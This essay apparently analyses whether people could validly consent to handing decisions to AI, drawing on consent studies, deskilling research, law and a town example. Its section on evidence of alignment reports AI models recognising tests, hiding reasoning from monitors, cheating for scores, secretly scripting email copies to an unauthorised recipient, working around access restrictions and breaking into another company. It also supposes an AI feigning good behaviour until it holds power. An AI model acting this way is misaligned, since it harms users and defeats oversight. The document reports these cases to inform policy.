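*Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used Claude to classify 1.5 million ordinary conversations that users had with it during one week in December 2025. The study looked for three kinds of harm: a conversation could leave people with false beliefs, give them value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act in ways that didn't fit their values. It doesn't treat deference as harmful in itself, since people sensibly defer to doctors.

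Severe risks were rare, and the most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. That would still be 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that has 100 million. When the researchers also counted moderate risks, the share reached about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but stayed below 1 per cent in those about software development. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users immediately regretted sending a partner or relative a message that the AI wrote, and said things such as "it wasn't me".

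A high satisfaction score is weak evidence of valid consent. Users rated the risky conversations above average even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because they didn't know it was false. Ratings fell below average when people had acted against their own values, and they often expressed regret in those conversations.

The study covers one company's users and examines each conversation separately, so it can't show whether someone changed her mind the next day or followed bad advice for months. It also doesn't show how anyone would decide about a lasting handover. The low rates suggest most people keep their judgement in ordinary use, but the people who sign up for a handover might not be typical. A user who tells a chatbot that she can't think for herself would probably be quicker to sign than one who uses it to fix a spreadsheet, and her consent would be more doubtful.

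In *On Liberty*, Mill allows a passer-by to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if it is certain to fall and there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only dangerous, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. On this principle, the evidence on persuasion justifies warning adults about a personal handover, and stopping those whose dependence on an AI has overwhelmed their judgement. It doesn't justify stopping other adults. The principle fits a common handover badly, because that would put other people at risk too.

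### Whether people could take control back

A right to withdraw is useful only to someone who can manage without the AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant while they worked on fractions, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of the remaining problems, and people who had worked alone solved 74 per cent. That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded weak participants from the control group more effectively than from the AI group. They fixed this in a second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, where the AI group solved 71 per cent and the control group 77 per cent. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65 per cent, while those who had asked for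 hints did about as well as the control group. But participants had chosen how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain this.

Other experiments have similar results and similar limits. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, against 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. This may be because people who find puzzles hard ask for help more often. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which programmers with access to AI learned an unfamiliar library less well, but warns that such trials don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

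Studies of doctors lasted longer, and their results differ. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Polish study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. After AI became routine, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent. Because the study compared two periods without randomising anyone, Sánchez treats the fall as an early signal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found larger polyps in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards, which isn't a significant change, and the less experienced ones didn't get worse either. This study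 wasn't randomised either, and its sample was small.

*Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has lost nothing that matters, because she has satellite navigation. The loss would matter if she wanted to stop using satellites. To withdraw from a handover, the teacher would need to understand her finances, question a doctor and put up with making mistakes, and no trial has tested whether people can still do such things after an AI has done them for years. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, says existing data can't settle whether AI erodes the learning of skills even across the population, because records of AI use show which tasks people do with it and not what they could do alone. For now, the studies give reason to check that people can still withdraw, but they don't show how quickly people would lose that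 ability.

### Children, dementia and people not yet born

Parents make major choices for children who can't consent. If a couple emigrate from Portugal to Canada with their two-year-old daughter, she will grow up with a different language, different friends and probably a different spouse, yet few people think her parents have wronged her. If she dislikes the result, she can move back to Portugal at eighteen, though she may not speak Portuguese well.

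Courts also give parents a good deal of freedom over religion. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court let Amish parents keep their children of 14 and 15 out of high school. The Court thought that another year or two of school would add little for children preparing for Amish life, and that those who later left would find work because employers value reliable people. Justice William Douglas dissented in part. He objected that only one of the children had told the trial court what she wanted, and that a child who hoped to be a pianist or an astronaut might lose that chance for good. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued, partly from this case, that children have a "right to an open future", so adults should keep important options available until the child can choose among them.

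The teacher's daughter could therefore let an AI choose her family's home, meals and schools without obviously wronging her children, if they learned to decide things for themselves and could refuse the arrangement as adults. The comparison with emigration and religion fails when the choice can't be undone. The emigrants' daughter can still go to Portugal, and an Amish boy who leaves can live among people outside his community, who may hire him. A child born under a permanent AI government of the whole world would have no other society to move to.

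Adults who can't make decisions are in some ways an easier case. Somebody already decides for an old man with advanced dementia, and an attentive AI might do it better than a relative who pays little attention. His sister may want to choose an AI for herself while she is well. The law of England and Wales lets her sign a lasting power of attorney, which remains in force after she loses the capacity to cancel it. So the law accepts some consent that a person can't later withdraw. It also lets the Court of Protection remove an attorney who abuses the role, and appointing an AI would be comparable only if the AI could be removed just as easily.

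People not yet born can't consent to anything, including the constitutions that humans write for them. David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying later doesn't amount to consent. He compared such people to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who doesn't accept the captain's authority merely because he declines to jump into the sea.

It is also hard to say that a handover would harm later generations. It would change who met whom, so within a few generations entirely different people would be born. If their lives were good, they couldn't claim that the handover had made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. But a man born into slavery may exist only because his grandparents met on the plantation, and he is still entitled to his freedom. Rousseau thought that even if a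 man could give himself away, he couldn't give away his children, because their freedom belongs to them. If that is right, even a unanimous vote of everyone alive could authorise an AI government only while later generations could still dismiss it.

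## What a voluntary handover would require in practice

Consent to an AI ruler seems valid only while people can still dismiss the AI, and much of the practical work is keeping that possible. The objections to a handover suggest eight requirements. People need evidence that the AI is aligned, and its powers need limits. Each person needs a recorded, informed choice, a trial period, and a way back with enough money to live on. Those who decline need protection, everyone needs a court that the AI doesn't control, and people have to agree on the rules of the handover. Existing law could supply much of this, but nobody can yet supply evidence that the AI is aligned.

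### Evidence that the AI is aligned

The retired teacher would need a figure for how often the AI that would run her life goes wrong, preferably from someone who doesn't profit if she signs. The nearest model is drug regulation, where a company tests a new medicine on people and an independent regulator checks the results before doctors may prescribe it.

Testing an AI can produce a figure, though not a very reassuring one. If an AI gets through n independent tests without a serious failure, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below

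3 ÷ n

After 30,000 tests without a serious failure, the AI's true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 10,000. If it makes 20 decisions a day for the teacher, it could fail her seriously about every 500 days. The calculation also assumes that the AI behaves in her house as it did in the tests. An AI that recognised the tests could pass all 30,000, and the results would not be evidence of what it would do with real power.

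Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges it very unlikely that the company's models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. It lists as one limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This is admirably candid, but "very unlikely" isn't a rate, and the company making the judgement sells the models.

Statements that autumn made the problem look harder. In September Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse, as he recounts in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026). In November Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relayed an Axios report that some unreleased models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning from the people who monitor them. In lectures the same month,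 Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argued that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He doesn't think any of the proposed fixes is reliable yet.

The misbehaviour companies disclosed that autumn was often minor, but some of it matters to anyone thinking of signing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, with minimal effect. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The teacher's AI would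 fill in her forms and read her email. Its makers couldn't tell her how often it would do something she hadn't agreed to, though these cases don't show that it would turn on her.

A person's evidence about the model she chose would also go out of date, because the company would replace that model with another within months. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) warns that tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. AI increasingly helps to build that generation. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) reported in September that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's model research and development, under human supervision.

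Anthropic's November statement on the danger of letting Claude build its own successors is relevant to a handover for life. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company added, in a filing for its share sale, that it might not recognise a sharp acceleration in AI development in time. If Claude's makers won't let it produce its successors unsupervised, the teacher has no good reason to let her AI choose its own replacement. Her consent should cover one named model and lapse when the company replaces it, unless she signs again. She would also need to know how much of the new model was built by AI, which Apollo asked for when it warned governments about handoff.

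Outside testers with better access could help. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release couldn't have caught incidents such as the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble began much earlier in development. It recommends giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic has promised to let such evaluators in, but Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted in mid-November that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. Anthropic has also slowed its work on new models by six weeks until January, and Amodei says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement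 de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*.

In late 2026, nobody can offer good enough evidence to justify a permanent handover. Handing over a narrow task that the teacher can take back requires much less evidence, because she might reasonably risk $500 on an AI that she shouldn't trust with her home.

### A defined scope

*Types of Handoff to AIs* separates handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when an AI could badly harm them if it chose to, and they rely on it not to. They can do this while making every decision themselves. If the teacher's AI only gives advice but has the passwords to all her accounts, she has to trust it completely. If instead it may move $500 a month between two funds, and her bank blocks anything larger, it makes decisions but she hardly has to trust it.

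A good scope therefore limits the damage the AI can do as well as listing its powers, and someone other than the AI has to enforce the limit. The nearest legal model is the power of attorney, a document that authorises one person to act for another. In England and Wales, the person who makes a lasting power of attorney can restrict it, for example by forbidding the sale of her house. But the attorney has to be an adult human or, for money and property, a trust company, so the teacher would have to appoint a person or a company to use the AI for her. The advantage is that a court could hold someone responsible.

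Banks can enforce limits of this kind today by refusing to process a transaction, which is a much stronger safeguard than instructing an AI not to make it. Limits are less reliable when an AI works on the open internet, since Anthropic also found Claude working around a restriction to reach data that should have required a token or payment.

A sensible handover by governments would exclude the largest questions. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers letting AIs deal with the risks of powerful AI itself, which already takes a great deal of trust, but still recommends that humans keep control of long-run decisions about values, such as how people should govern the Earth.

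### An informed and recorded choice

English law already has most of the procedure a voluntary handover would need. When someone makes a lasting power of attorney, an independent person must certify that they understand it and that nobody is pressing them to sign. A public office registers the document after a waiting period in which others can object.

A handover to an AI needs a long waiting period, because the effect of a persuasive AI conversation mostly wears off within ten months. The person handing over control could sign a form, wait a year and sign again, and the handover would take effect only after the second signature. Whoever certifies the handover should take no money from the AI's maker and should question the person without the AI present.

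Advance decisions, in which people refuse a medical treatment before they lose the ability to decide, offer another useful rule. Under the Mental Capacity Act, such a refusal doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to think that something the patient didn't foresee has happened and would have changed her mind. A handover could lapse in the same way, say if a foreign government bought the company that made the AI. A human official or a court would have to judge whether the change was big enough to end the handover, because the AI would have an interest in the answer.

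A country could set all this up in a year or two, but the form would still not state the risks.

### A trial period and a way back

A trial handover should end on a fixed date unless the person renews it, so that doing nothing returns control to her. Legislatures do the same when they give a law an expiry date, but renewal easily becomes routine. The US Congress set sixteen surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006.

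A trial also can't show how an AI would behave once nobody could remove it. An AI that wanted lasting power would have reason to behave just as a good AI would until it had that power. Five successful years are fair evidence that the AI can manage a pension, but poor evidence for making the arrangement permanent. Repeatedly renewing a handover for fixed terms is safer. Individuals could start trials like this now, with money or household decisions.

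Ending a trial is useful only if humans regain control. A United Nations scientific panel described loss of control this September as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that standard, a permanent handover is a loss of control that people have chosen. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs might later return decisions to humans, for example because they concluded that the handover had lacked broad agreement. That would be welcome, but humans would have no guarantee of it.

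*What Success Might Look Like* describes a more demanding standard, in which humans permanently keep the ability to redirect the AIs around them. People could tell an AI to stop doing something even when it was strongly convinced that they wanted it done. Under this standard, the AI must give back the teacher's savings even if it is sure, and perhaps right, that she will invest them badly.

She would also have to know how to use them. A commenter on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* compares human competence to a stock that people draw down. AI first takes over the difficult decisions, which are the ones that taught people judgement. Nobody notices the loss while the AI performs well. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) want developers to design AI agents so that the people who supervise them keep their skills.

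In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it worried that autopilots were eroding their skills. A teacher who has handed her finances to an AI could likewise run them herself every March to stay in practice. She should also keep enough money to live on for six months in an account the AI can't touch.

A way to reverse a handover is probably easier to arrange in late 2026 than it will be at any later time. Most people who rely on AI started recently, and they can still go back to human accountants, doctors and clerks.

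### Protecting holdouts, and a court to do it

To protect people who decline, a law would have to guarantee that they can still open a bank account, see a doctor and deal with officials without using an AI, at a price they can afford. Laws on cash are a modest precedent. New Jersey has required most shops to accept cash since 2019, and Sweden, where few people still use it, has required its largest banks to provide it since 2021. Similar rules for AI are feasible now. Protecting the job of an accountant who declines would be much harder, because a law can't easily make clients pay for slower work.

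Someone has to enforce these guarantees, and European law already gives courts a starting point. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by a machine if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. They can waive this right by explicit consent, for example to let a program decide on a loan application, but they can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The article also lets a law authorise automated decisions without consent if it includes suitable safeguards, which leaves people who refuse more exposed than those who consent.

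The court needs its own experts, its own evidence, and someone who can stop the system when the judge orders it. Otherwise it can only approve what the machine decided. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using a simpler system, SyRI, which flagged people for possible welfare fraud, partly because outsiders couldn't check how it worked. Today's courts could probably do the same to an AI that runs a town's services. They couldn't stop a superintelligence that refused to obey, and an enforcer strong enough to make it obey would raise the guarantor dilemma again.

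### A common decision on the rules

People have to decide together on the court and the rules for leaving, and Canada has worked out how a democracy might handle a similar decision. In 1998 its Supreme Court ruled that Quebec had no right to leave the country unilaterally, but that if a clear majority of Quebecers voted to leave on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have to negotiate. The negotiators would have to consider everyone's interests, including those of minorities within Quebec.

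The Court had a recent example of an unclear question in Quebec's 1995 referendum. The provincial government had asked voters whether Quebec should become sovereign after offering Canada a new partnership, under a bill and an agreement that the question mentioned but didn't explain. Voters rejected the proposal by 50.6 per cent to 49.4. A town that asked residents whether it should "use AI to improve services" would repeat the mistake. A clear question would state which powers the AI would hold, for how long, and how residents could end the arrangement.

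Under a rule like Canada's on secession, a vote for AI government would start negotiations with the people who voted against it, which would give holdouts far more than a simple majority vote would. Canada's Parliament weakened its rule somewhat with the Clarity Act of 2000, which lets the House of Commons judge after a vote whether the majority was clear enough. A country voting on AI should set the threshold beforehand, when neither side knows the result.

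A minority that chooses AI government may also contain a smaller group that refuses it. The Cree of northern Quebec held their own vote in 1995, and about 96 per cent of voters chose to stay in Canada. If one valley in a region that chose AI government had voted overwhelmingly against it, the same principle might entitle the valley to stay out.

Towns and democratic countries could adopt such rules today. The most detailed proposal for the whole world is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Until then, they ban rapid, automated acceleration of AI research, publish what happens in the largest training centres, and let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of AI capability. Each government can also destroy the other's new computing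 power if the deal breaks down. The handover takes place in 2040.

Ten extra years of open research would greatly improve the evidence, so a handover then would be far better founded than one in 2030. But the governments set the timetable, and while a woman in Ohio has some influence over hers, a woman in Shanghai can't vote hers out. Teslo calls the plan the most concrete account of handover, but it gives neither woman a right to decline, which is the choice supporters of personal handover care about most. Once superintelligences held all the power, neither could move to a country with a human government. The ability to reverse course protects each country from the other, but it wouldn't obviously let people undo the handover itself.

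### AI representatives that vote for one person

Collective decisions take time, and many people would like an AI to make them on their behalf. An AI representative like those Alexander imagines for his Parliament of Angels would need to learn its owner's views, perhaps from a long interview and her past votes. For each proposal, it would predict how she would vote if she had read the whole text, tell her its prediction, and vote that way unless she stepped in before a deadline. English law doesn't allow this yet. A voter can appoint another person as a proxy, but the Mental Capacity Act doesn't let anyone vote under a lasting power of attorney.

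The best-known test of such predictions is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which correctly predicted about 69 per cent of their answers to a long-running survey of American attitudes. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers. The often quoted figure of 85 per cent is the model's accuracy divided by the participants' consistency, not the share of answers the model got right.

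Later results were less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built AI copies of Americans who had already answered hundreds of questions, then compared the copies with the real people in 19 new studies. The correlation between their answers averaged about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The copies were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate, so the people politicians already listen to least might also get the worst representatives. Newer models may do better, but even a perfectly accurate copy can't report an opinion that the person hasn't formed yet.

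How much these errors matter depends on whether they cancel out. Suppose a million people use representatives that get 10 per cent of votes wrong, and 52 per cent of the people support a new hospital. If the errors go equally in both directions, the recorded support is

0.52 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.516

and the hospital passes. But if all the representatives run on one model, and it leans against public spending, it may wrongly turn a tenth of the supporters into opponents and make no errors the other way. Then support is

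0.52 × 0.9 = 0.468

and the hospital fails. With this lean, a proposal needs the real support of about 56 per cent of voters to pass. No single owner would notice much, since her representative would be wrong only occasionally.

Officials could detect a lean by asking a random 1,000 people to vote directly and comparing their votes with the ones their representatives cast. This would measure the lean to within about 2 percentage points, which is enough to catch the hospital error but not a one-point lean, which could still decide a close vote. Using several models from different companies would also help, as long as they don't all lean the same way. In *What Success Might Look Like*, AIs from a rival company check an assistant's plans and question it about its intentions.

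Negotiating is even harder for a representative. To trade longer library hours for lower bus fares, it has to know how much its owner cares about each, which a survey answer doesn't show. In late 2026 an AI could usefully read the proposals for its owner and suggest a vote, but the published tests don't support letting it vote unchecked.

### A town of 10,000

Suppose 6,000 people in a town of 10,000 choose AI administration and 4,000 want to keep human administration, with children counted with their parents. Nobody moves away, so the two groups share the same streets.

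| | Each resident can choose | One rule for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| **Schools** | Whether an AI or a head teacher runs the school | What every child must learn, and who pays for a second school |
| **Police** | Whether an AI helps with a complaint | Patrols, emergency calls and the use of force |
| **Tax** | Whether an AI prepares the tax return | Rates, valuations and penalties |
| **Water** | Whether an AI handles the bill | Treatment, pressure and repairs |
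| **Changing one's mind** | When to leave | Notice, grants and spare places |

Schools are fairly easy to divide. Say the town has 1,500 pupils, and a school costs $1 million a year to keep open plus $8,000 for each pupil. A second school then adds $1 million a year. If the 4,000 holdouts had to cover that, each would pay $250 more a year to keep the school they already had. But if the AI school spends only $4,000 on each of its 900 pupils, it saves $3.6 million a year, or $600 for each of the 6,000. They could pay for the second school, at about $167 each, and still be $433 ahead, while the holdouts would pay the same as before.

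This works less well if the human school shrinks, because the fixed cost per pupil rises from about $1,700 with 600 pupils to about $6,700 with 150. The town would have to decide in advance how small the school could get before it closed, or people who declined might lose it a few years later.

The town can't divide its police, so an AI that ran them would police both groups. With 60 per cent in favour, the town could reasonably try this for a fixed term. The two groups might agree to let the AI take emergency calls under published rules, while human officers decide on arrests and force. The 6,000 supporters would get faster responses, and the 4,000 opponents would know that no machine could order their arrest.

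Most decisions about using AI in taxation also have to be made collectively. Anyone can let an AI fill in their own return, but if an AI valued half the houses in a street and a human valued the rest, neighbours in identical houses would get different bills. The town therefore needs one valuation method for all houses and a right of appeal to a human.

Water leaves even less room for choice, because everyone shares the same pipes. But an AI could run the pumps well, and few holdouts would object if human engineers could switch to manual control. The engineers should run the plant by hand for a day every few months so they don't forget how.

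Suppose a woman who chose AI administration changes her mind after five years. She gives three months' notice to a human clerk. The AI hands over her records in a form she can read, and ends or transfers the contracts it made for her. Her son moves to the human school, which reserves some places for such transfers and gives him extra lessons in whatever his AI tutor used to do for him. She also gets a grant of $5,000. If 2 per cent of the 6,000 leave each year, the grants cost $600,000 a year, or $100 for each person in the group, still well below what they save.

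She can't take back the votes her representative cast in those five years, and some of her new neighbours may resent the laws that passed because of them. She can get her son out of the AI's school in three months, but the AI will keep deciding how quickly police reach her house until about one in six of the people who chose it have changed their minds too.
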